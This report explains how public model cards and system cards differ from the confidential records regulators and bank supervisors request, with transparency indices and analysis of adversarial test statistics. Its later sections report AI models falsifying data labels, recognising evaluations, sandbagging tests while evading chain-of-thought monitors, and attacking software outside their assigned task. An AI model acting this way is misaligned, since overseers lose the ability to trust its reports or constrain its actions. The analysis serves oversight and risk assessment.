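# Public Model Cards and the Confidential Documentation Regulators Require

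## What are model cards, and who else receives documents about a model?

A model card is a document in which an AI model's developer describes the model's intended use, test results and known limits. Developers publish the card when they release the model. For the most capable models, they now publish a longer report, called a system card, which also covers safety tests and safeguards. Developers also keep unpublished records. Regulators can demand some of these, and business customers can obtain others under contract. Independent testers may get access to the model itself. The difference between the public and confidential records matters most to organisations that must answer to a supervisor for a model they use but did not build.

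Suppose that a US bank buys access to a large language model, the kind behind AI chatbots, to help its staff assess loan applications. Its risk team reads the developer's public model card before signing the contract. At the next routine examination, the supervisor asks which of the developer's subcontractors handle the bank's client data and how the bank knows that they meet its standards. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), citing three unnamed people familiar with the examinations, reports that examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began asking about subcontractors in 2026. They also began asking what data an AI tool can reach or infer beyond its authorised limits, and who has the authority to shut it down. A model card describes the model and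 usually has no section for the developer's subcontractors, so the bank has to get that information from the developer. The bank has to explain its own controls itself, because the developer doesn't know them.

Banks complain that they often cannot get documentation from model vendors. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (May 2026) reports that banks may be unable to obtain development information, test results or performance data from large vendors, while some examiners demand documents that do not exist. The report drew on a roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase and the AI developer Anthropic. The association represents banks and wants examiners to stop faulting them for such gaps, so this is one side's account. A survey in ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models* is consistent with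 the complaint. The survey found that 70% of banks used third parties to develop, run or validate models in 2025, and only 38% of respondents rated their vendors' technical descriptions as moderately good or better. However, ProSight asked about outside models in general, and its figures do not separate out the large AI developers.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examinations whose title is the term the agency now uses for artificial intelligence. The framework lists vendor risk among the sixteen components that examiners may consider. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks. An examiner can therefore ask about the vendor's testing or its subcontractors, but no rule in the framework specifies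 which documents the bank must hold.

### From the model card to the system card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. Eight of the nine researchers were at Google. They were responding to failures that people had discovered only after companies put their systems into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found, for example, that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed disproportionate errors for darker-skinned women. Buyers of those systems had no way to learn about these problems beforehand.

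The remedy was a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Its main demand was that developers break test results down by group, and by combinations of groups, since an average can hide a failure. A face detector might do acceptably for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall and still miss many darker-skinned women. Around these results the paper arranged nine headings:

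- model details, such as the developer, version, date and type of model;
- intended use, including uses that the developer considers out of scope;
- factors, meaning the groups, instruments and environments across which performance may vary;
- metrics;
- evaluation data;
- training data;
- quantitative analyses, where the broken-down results go;
- ethical considerations;
- caveats and recommendations.

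Mitchell and colleagues did not intend the model card to be a complete record. They expected a single card to serve engineers, companies choosing a product, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. They also wrote that the section on model details was not "a requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques", and they accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in any detail. Some of what critics now find missing from public cards was therefore optional from the start. A card written for so many kinds of reader, with an explicit allowance for commercial secrets, was bound to leave a regulator with further questions.

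The format was also designed for models that perform a single task. The paper's two worked examples were a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. A developer can describe the task, test set and error rates of such a model on a page. A large language model can draft contracts, write software and answer chemistry questions, and its score on any of these tasks can change with the wording of the tester's instructions. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the original template does not tell developers to link each ability they report to a particular test, set of instructions and scoring method. It has a heading for ethics but no dedicated section for safety evaluations and risk assessments, which have become central to judging these models.

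Developers of the most capable models filled that space with the system card. The model is the trained network alone, while the system is the product people use, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, filters that block some requests or answers, and monitoring for misuse. The same network can behave safely with those layers and dangerously without them, so a report on the released product has to cover both the network and the layers. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as the leading example.

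By the end of 2025, publishing model cards had become more common but not standardized. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the public documents for recent models from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Transparency Atlas* and found large differences in scope, depth and emphasis. They also read 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Across all these documents, usage information appeared under 97 different headings. A document's title is therefore a weak guide to its contents, and a customer who has read one developer's card cannot assume that a competitor's card covers the same topics.

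### The four readers

Four groups need documents about a model, for different reasons. The public, including researchers, journalists and people affected by the model's decisions, needs to learn what the model can do and how it fails. Business customers need to judge whether the model suits their purpose and to meet their own legal duties when they use it. Regulators need to check whether the developer has tested the model and controlled its risks as the law requires. External evaluators, who independently test the developer's models or review its evidence, need to repeat the developer's tests and look for what those tests missed.

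These needs diverge once a document gets specific. For example, testers might find a phrasing that makes a model ignore its safety rules one time in twenty. An evaluator would want the exact phrasing to retest the model after the developer fixes the fault. A regulator would want the failure rate and proof of the fix. The bank with the loan tool would want to know whether the weakness could expose its clients' data. Members of the public would have good reason to know that the weakness existed, but if the developer published the phrasing before fixing the fault, any reader could use it to attack the model.

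Evaluators usually need access to a model as well as documents about it. The Code of Practice is a voluntary European code from July 2025 for developers of general-purpose AI models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including variants with minimal safety restrictions, unless a similarly safe model is already available.

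Regulated business customers, such as banks, hospitals and public agencies, read the developer's documents as buyers and then have to write their own accounts of the model for the bodies that supervise them. They cannot include information the developer has not given them, and they may have promised the developer not to share some of what they have learned.

### The legal terms

Much of the vocabulary for these documents comes from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots and coding tools are the standard examples, but the smile detector of 2019 would not qualify.

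The Act puts heavier duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, which means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so Article 51 uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. A model is presumed to have systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

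A common rule of thumb shows where the line falls. For many language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) times the number of tokens (the fragments of words in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text comes to

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25,

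just over the threshold. As Teichmann observes, developers know the scale of their own training and so know whether they have crossed it. An outsider needs both figures to do the sum, and where a developer keeps either one secret the outsider has to estimate. Even the question of which rules apply to a model can thus turn on unpublished information.

One of the heavier duties is *adversarial testing*, or red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. A tester might disguise a request for help with a weapon as a scene from a novel, or hide a command in a web page that the model will read, and record how often the model complies. Unlike ordinary tests, which measure how well a model does the work people ask of it, adversarial tests measure how well it resists attack. A supervisor who asks whether a bank's tool is safe from manipulation is asking for evidence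 from adversarial tests.

Under the EU AI Act, a *downstream provider* is a company that builds another developer's model into its own AI system, while a *deployer* is a company that uses an AI system in its work. One company can be both. A European bank that buys a finished credit-scoring product is a deployer. If its own engineers build the scoring tool using another developer's model, the bank is also a downstream provider. Article 53 of the Act, *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires the developer to give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. The article doesn't require the developer to give deployers this information, so a bank that bought the finished product has to rely on the company that sold it.

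Article 53 splits the documentation by reader. The developer must keep a technical file on training, testing and evaluation, which national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can request. It must also give a second set of information to downstream providers. The only document it has to publish is a summary of the content used for training. Teichmann writes that the Act's documentation duties align closely with the model cards of 2019. They do cover similar subjects, but for different readers. Mitchell and colleagues wanted test results and limits in a document that anyone could open, while under Article 53 most of that material goes to authorities and downstream providers. A developer that publishes a full model card in Europe therefore does more than the article requires.

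Two legal devices keep the rest confidential. In EU law, a *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's recipe for mixing its training data could qualify. A *confidentiality agreement* is a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to pass it on. Such agreements help protect trade secrets, because a developer that sent its recipe to customers without one would find it hard to argue later that it had taken reasonable steps. Officials sign no such agreement, but Article 53 requires them to treat whatever they obtain under it, including trade secrets, according to the Act's confidentiality rules. The article also requires developers to inform downstream providers, but this duty does not affect the protection of trade secrets, and the two sides can disagree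 about how much that lets the developer withhold.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and apply to every such model released in the EU since then. The AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now formally demand documents or answers from a developer (a "request for information" under Article 91 of the Act) or require access to a model. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

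## What do public model cards cover, and what do they leave out?

In the system cards of 2026, safety tests take up far more space than how the developer built the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is at least 210 pages long, and less than one page covers the training data and process. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in fields such as biology. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, divides its space between safety tests and development in a similar way.

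### Two cards from September 2026

The tables of contents give a rough measure of how much each company wrote on each subject.

| Subject | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | under 1 page | about 1 page |
| Severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 45 pages | a section that begins on page 71 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | 49 pages | about 24 pages |
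| Whether monitoring would catch misbehaviour | 8 of the alignment pages | about 28 pages |
| Political and social bias | 5 pages | no heading in the first 70 pages |
| Scores on coding, mathematics and office work | most of a 40-page section | no heading in the first 70 pages |
| Model welfare (whether the model's own apparent preferences and distress deserve attention) | 27 pages | no heading in the first 70 pages |

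Each company also reports how its model handles harmful requests and how often the model makes things up. Both test for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the model processes. Both include some results from outside testers, although Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself.

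Mitchell and colleagues made the breakdown of results by group central to the original model card, but it has become a minor topic. Anthropic gives three pages to a standard test of social bias. The part of OpenAI's card on everyday behaviour has headings for health questions and for users under 18, but none for bias.

Anthropic describes its training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names its web crawler and gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. It does not name the datasets or say how much each contributed, and the training section omits the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Readers lack both figures they would need to check the model against the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations using the rule of thumb from the previous section.

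A long model card can still omit basic technical details. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the June 2026 card for the previous version a "giant system card". *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed that version's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

The pattern held in November, when Anthropic announced its next versions in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on the 9th. Two days later, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new system cards, found "no meaningful differences" between the new card's training section and earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the launch date given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI kept a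 heading for data and training but rearranged the rest. The assessment of severe risks was section 10 of the September card, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists it as section 2 of the new one. Readers comparing these two OpenAI cards, published eleven weeks apart, have to match them subject by subject.

Other developers have written more about the resources behind a model. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed cards in late 2025 and found detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability in Google's card for Gemini 3. Meta's card for Llama 4, an open-weight model (one whose trained network anyone can download), emphasised the model's environmental footprint and its behaviour after fine-tuning, which is further training by users. People who download a model have to run and adapt it without the developer's help, so its card has to cover practical matters that customers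 of a hosted service can ignore.

Developers also edit cards after publishing them. In the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) recorded on 22 September that it had updated some alignment tests and added the new results in an appendix. A week later it added another appendix, on a family of always-on agents that run on the model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the original Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and two days later corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" in several charts. Some models have no full card of their own. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. A bank that relies on a card in its own records would do well to save a dated copy, along with any earlier card that it builds on.

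### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Page counts show which subjects a developer covers but are a poor measure of how much it reveals on each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index that began in 2023, measured disclosure item by item. It covers foundation models, a term roughly equivalent to the AI Act's "general-purpose AI models".

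The researchers wrote 100 indicators, each a question with a written standard for a satisfactory answer, and the total gives a score out of 100. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into the model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data or the computation used in the final training run. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 concern who uses the model after release, under what rules, and how the developer responds to misuse.

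The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked each company to submit a report on its own practices, and seven of the 13 did. The team gathered public information for the other six, which were Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It used AI agents to help search and checked every item they found. Companies could then respond and clarify their practices.

The average score was 40.69, and the companies fell into three groups.

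| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, and met six indicators that no other company met. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The spread suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, since at least one company could answer nearly every question in public. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and releases its flagship model openly, so it may lose less than OpenAI would by disclosing how its model was built.

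Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about evaluations, but mostly published results without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, meaning how many of the test questions also appeared in the training text. Without that figure, a reader, such as a bank choosing a model for loan work by its score on a finance test, can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

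Companies that released their models' weights didn't always disclose other information about them. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also release weights, averaged 30. A company can therefore run a model on its own machines, inspect every parameter, and still not know what the developer trained it on. The type of customer was a better guide to a developer's score. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored consistently higher than those that sell to consumers or to both. Wan and colleagues do not establish why. Business buyers may be asking for the information, or these companies may put more effort into their answers.

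Five of the 13 companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers say this is because big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, as well as some that OpenAI did not. One of the two exceptions was the policy on keeping and deleting data, about which Anthropic did not disclose enough. For a bank with client records to protect, that item could matter more than all the other indicators on which the two companies differ.

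### Did transparency fall between 2024 and 2025?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency deteriorated, but they had also changed which companies they scored, the questions and how they collected answers, and each change affects the comparison.

The effect of the new companies can be estimated. Thirteen scores with an average of 40.69 add up to about 529. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were new to the index. xAI scored 14. Alibaba and DeepSeek probably scored about 30 each, because they and Meta averaged 30 and Meta, which lost 29 points and half its score, must have been near 30 itself. Without the three newcomers the average would be

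(529 − 14 − 60) / 10 = 45.5.

Leaving out Midjourney, the other company at the bottom, would raise it to about 49. Both figures are still well below 58, but neither is a like-for-like average, because at least four of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition were missing in 2025.

Companies that appeared in both years lost points too. Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. New entrants cannot explain these losses, though new or more demanding questions could. The seven indicators on monitoring after release formed a new category, and only one of the seven on impact came from the earlier editions. In those editions, developers had to describe several of their model's capabilities, while in 2025 they had to say which capabilities they had specifically optimised for in the last stages of training. A company that published the same material in both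 years could therefore have scored lower the second time.

The change in reporting also mattered. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report, which gave each one a chance to publish missing answers. In 2025 some companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit one. Mistral's score fell sharply while Anthropic's barely changed, so the lack of a report may have contributed to Mistral's drop but cannot explain the whole decline.

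Stronger evidence comes from companies that stopped publishing information they used to publish. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations, about one-seventeenth of the AI Act's threshold, and estimated the energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures, even though it was one of the top scorers. A change in scoring method cannot explain that. Disclosure did decline somewhat, but the drop from 58 to 40 doesn't measure by how much.

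### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues, whose survey of headings appeared in the previous section, also built an automated scoring system, which produced a very different ranking. For a given model and subject, such as jailbreaks, the program searches the web for relevant passages in model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models each label the coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent. The program takes the majority label for each subject and combines the weighted results into a percentage. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars.

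The scoring is weighted towards safety, with 25 of 100 points for safety evaluations and 20 for critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Training data counts for 15 points, and hardware, software and energy together count for 5. Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 out of a possible 200, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). Each of these subjects was worth four points per model.

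xAI was among the leaders here and tied for last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The two results are compatible because the scorers were looking for different things. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, subjects that carry heavy weight in the Atlas. The index has 34 questions on data, computation and other resources, and 36 on use and policies after release. A company that publishes its safety tests and little else will do well on one scale and badly on the other. A buyer who sees either score quoted should find out which subjects it covers before relying on it.

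The same team read 100 cards on Hugging Face and found signs of a similar imbalance among ordinary models. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often only in general terms. A card can list the hardware needed to run a model without disclosing how much computation went into building it, so the high figure for computing requirements is consistent with the index's finding that companies hide their training computation.

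The Atlas's labels record how detailed a passage is, not whether it is accurate. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between the program's labels and human readers' judgments. They describe 23 subsections, but their table of weights has 36 entries, which makes the calculation hard to reproduce. They acknowledge that developers could write documents to raise their scores, but argue that requiring specific detail makes this harder.

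The Atlas uses Annex IV of the AI Act as a baseline, which lists what belongs in the technical file for a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The makers of such systems keep this file for the authorities and have no general duty to publish it. If a model falls short of Annex IV on the Atlas's scale, its developer may still have broken no rule, because the program searched only public sources for material that the law requires in a private file.

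### Records that exist but are not public

In both projects, a developer that sent the AI Office a complete account of its training data but published none of it could receive the same score for that subject as a developer that had kept no records.

For the 2024 edition of the index, researchers asked companies for reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This ranged from simple confirmations that they had used no human labour to create training data to more substantial details, such as the amount of computation and the hardware behind their flagship models. The companies already had most of this information but had not published it.

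For Anthropic's overall judgment of the risk from a misbehaving model, the Fable 5.1 card links to a redacted version of an August 2026 risk report. A scorer who works from public documents can see that passages are missing but cannot tell whether they contain a line of commercial detail or a serious finding.

In other cases there may be no record to release. A developer may never have measured the overlap between its training text and a particular test, or counted how many hospitals use its model through a reseller. When a vendor doesn't answer a bank's question, the bank may not know whether the record exists. It can ask for an existing record in contract negotiations, but if nobody has done the measurement, it has to run its own test or choose another model.

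## How much do public cards say about adversarial testing and systemic risk?

Public system cards contain plenty of adversarial test results but much less about how the tests were run. In the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations searched for jailbreaks and found none that met its severity criteria. That should reassure a bank only if the testers had enough time, tried hard enough and attacked the same model and safeguards that the bank will use. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how many days they worked or how many attacks they tried.

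### What a reader needs to know about a test

To judge an adversarial test, a reader needs to know:

- who ran it, and whether they work for the developer;
- how long they had;
- what access they had, such as whether they could read the model's reasoning or see which safeguard had blocked them;
- which version of the model they attacked, and which safeguards were running;
- how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, for example with better instructions, extra tools or more computing time;
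- how they scored the results, including refusals and partial successes;
- how often the model failed, over how many attempts, and how uncertain that rate is;
- what the developer fixed afterwards, and whether the attack still worked when someone tried it again.

The Astra card shows why test results are hard to interpret without knowing how much time the testers had. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. On two of those days it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because it had little time to test and because,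 at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in half of the samples that it was aware of being evaluated.

What a test shows depends on which version of the model was tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested versions of Astra with safeguards and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Testing the helpful-only version shows what someone could get from the model after defeating its refusals, while testing the safeguarded versions shows what an ordinary user would encounter. In one test, a safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

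A failure rate means little without the number of attempts. When testers see no failures in n independent attempts, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/n. Apollo also ran a variant of its labelling task in which the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do. Astra produced none in 20,000 runs, so its true rate under those conditions is probably below

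3 / 20,000 = 0.015%.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for the four jailbreak teams without knowing how many attempts they made. The success rate could be as high as 3% if the teams made 100 attempts between them, but no higher than 0.03% if they made 10,000. Both limits are rough, because human attackers learn from each attempt, so the attempts are not independent.

It also matters whether the rate is per attempt or per attacker. In OpenAI's automated test of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario and estimated that 8.5% of attacks would succeed at least once. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but repetition alone would widen the gap. An attack that works 0.21% of the time has, over 15 independent attempts, a chance of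 success of

1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 3.1%.

A bank whose loan tool reads documents from thousands of applicants, some of whom may try more than once, should plan around the figure for repeated attempts.

### Cyber misuse in two system cards

Cybersecurity is a good area to apply the checklist to, because Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" there under the company's framework for severe risks. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

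The table compares the full Astra card, that card's opening overview, and the cyber paragraph in the executive summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. Many buyers will read only the summaries. "Absent" in the last two columns means the reader has to look for the fact in the body of the card.

| What a reader needs | Astra, full card | Astra, overview | Opus 5.5, cyber summary |
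|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Stated for abilities; jailbreak teams unnamed | Summarised | Summarised |
| Time | Absent for outside testers | Absent | Absent |
| Access | Stated for jailbreak teams | Absent | Absent |
| Version and safeguards | Stated for some tests | Absent | Summarised |
| Effort | Stated for OpenAI's own tests | Summarised | Absent |
| Scoring | Stated for abilities; summarised for jailbreaks | Absent | Summarised, relative to earlier models |
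| Failure rate | Stated for OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks: Astra refused 91.5% (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%); absent for the outside jailbreak teams | Summarised | Summarised: no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
| Fixes | Summarised | Summarised | Summarised |

The full card is much more useful than either summary, but the missing entries still affect how to read it. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see one when they supervised Astra without advising it. Astra broke into a test build of a web browser after 29 hours and into the official release after another 12.

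The difference may come from how much effort went into each test. OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, but the card does not give equivalent figures for Irregular's tests or define "fully hardened", so readers can't tell whether Irregular's targets were tougher or its testing was less intensive.

OpenAI is more open about scoring. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to exploit known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI warns that Astra may have learned about old flaws in training, which would inflate the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different published one it recalled and got full marks. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

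The entry on fixes has the least detail. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that made Astra help with attack software, and the company "implemented mitigations". It doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were or whether they still worked when it retested them before release. The retest result may be the most important fact on the list for a regulated customer, because a supervisor will usually accept that a weakness existed if someone can show that it has been fixed.

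Anthropic's summary shows how much test results depend on which safeguards are running. It describes the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared. Both results can be true because the first is about the protected product and the second is about the underlying model. A company that gave its regulator only one of them would present a misleading picture.

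Readers also need to know whether two scores come from the same tasks. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results on a cyber test called CyScenarioBench: 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a note under the table, each company's scores come from a different set of tasks, so the table can't show which company's model is better at cyberattacks.

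### Counting refusals as successes

A model that refuses a question in a test of dangerous abilities may or may not be able to answer it, so evaluators have to decide how to score refusals. For four tests of biological knowledge, OpenAI published a raw score and an adjusted one that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The tests concern the company's "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The threshold for each test is an estimate of how well human experts do.

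| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to find in print) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Only the tacit knowledge result crosses its threshold because of the adjustment. That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers before the adjustment and 54 after it, which implies 16 refusals. One could also leave the refusals out altogether:

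38 / (60 − 16) = 86%.

SecureBio does this for its own knowledge tests, reported in the same card. The same answers can therefore score 63%, 86% or 90%. Readers comparing SecureBio's figures with OpenAI's need to know that the two treat refusals differently.

The adjusted 90% counts every question Astra declined as a correct answer. OpenAI calls such scores a conservative upper bound. If Astra would have gotten some of those questions wrong, the company overestimates the danger and applies stronger safeguards than it needs, which is safer than underestimating it. But this method also raises a model's score when it refuses more questions. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its scores to safety training. Someone comparing adjusted scores over time could therefore mistake an increase in refusals for an increase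 in knowledge.

The 90% figure may still understate what the model could do, because the adjustment deals only with refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that better prompting or further training could draw out more than its tests did. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High did not depend on this one test, because the model passed two of the other thresholds on unadjusted scores.

A helpful-only version rarely refuses, which avoids most of the guesswork. OpenAI used one to test for its "Critical" level, at which a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. On a test of predicting how viruses interact with host cells, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only one 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals evidently hid little of the model's ability on this test. The threshold is less certain than the scores, however. OpenAI says it was difficult to set and was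 based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, cites the treatment of refusals as a value judgment that looks technical. She considers the choice defensible but objects that the card doesn't identify it as a choice about which error to prefer. That seems a little harsh on OpenAI, which gives its reason and publishes both scores, so readers can undo the adjustment. Her argument is stronger for the industry as a whole, because another developer could treat refusals differently and explain less. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgments, and to require each developer to state what it decided at each point and why.

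### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by having another model read the chain of thought. This works less well with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning and often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When the models were given a rule for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed it in 60.9% of passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

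The more worrying results concern sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told both models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

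OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the model anyway. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. In its tests, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and most of the evasion appeared only when researchers told the model to evade. Monitors that could see actions also did far better on conspicuous misconduct. In one experiment, researchers instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack.

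However, some of the evidence for better alignment depends on reading the chain of thought. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with each model, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. To explain the whole improvement, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be 47% (34/73) of its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card gives no detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour in this simulation, so readers can't rule that out from these figures alone.

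Other tests make it unlikely that the improvement is illusory, because they measure what the model did. In one, the models worked on extremely hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute were less reassuring. In its simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects that were not part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated had affected its actions. Together, these tests support a claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor in many settings,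 but they don't show that it will stay within unstated limits.

Weaker monitoring also makes low scores on the ability tests less reliable evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model could underperform without anyone noticing. Low scores on the biology tests kept Astra out of the Critical category. OpenAI's experiments show that Astra can hide sandbagging when instructed to, but they don't show that it did so in those tests.

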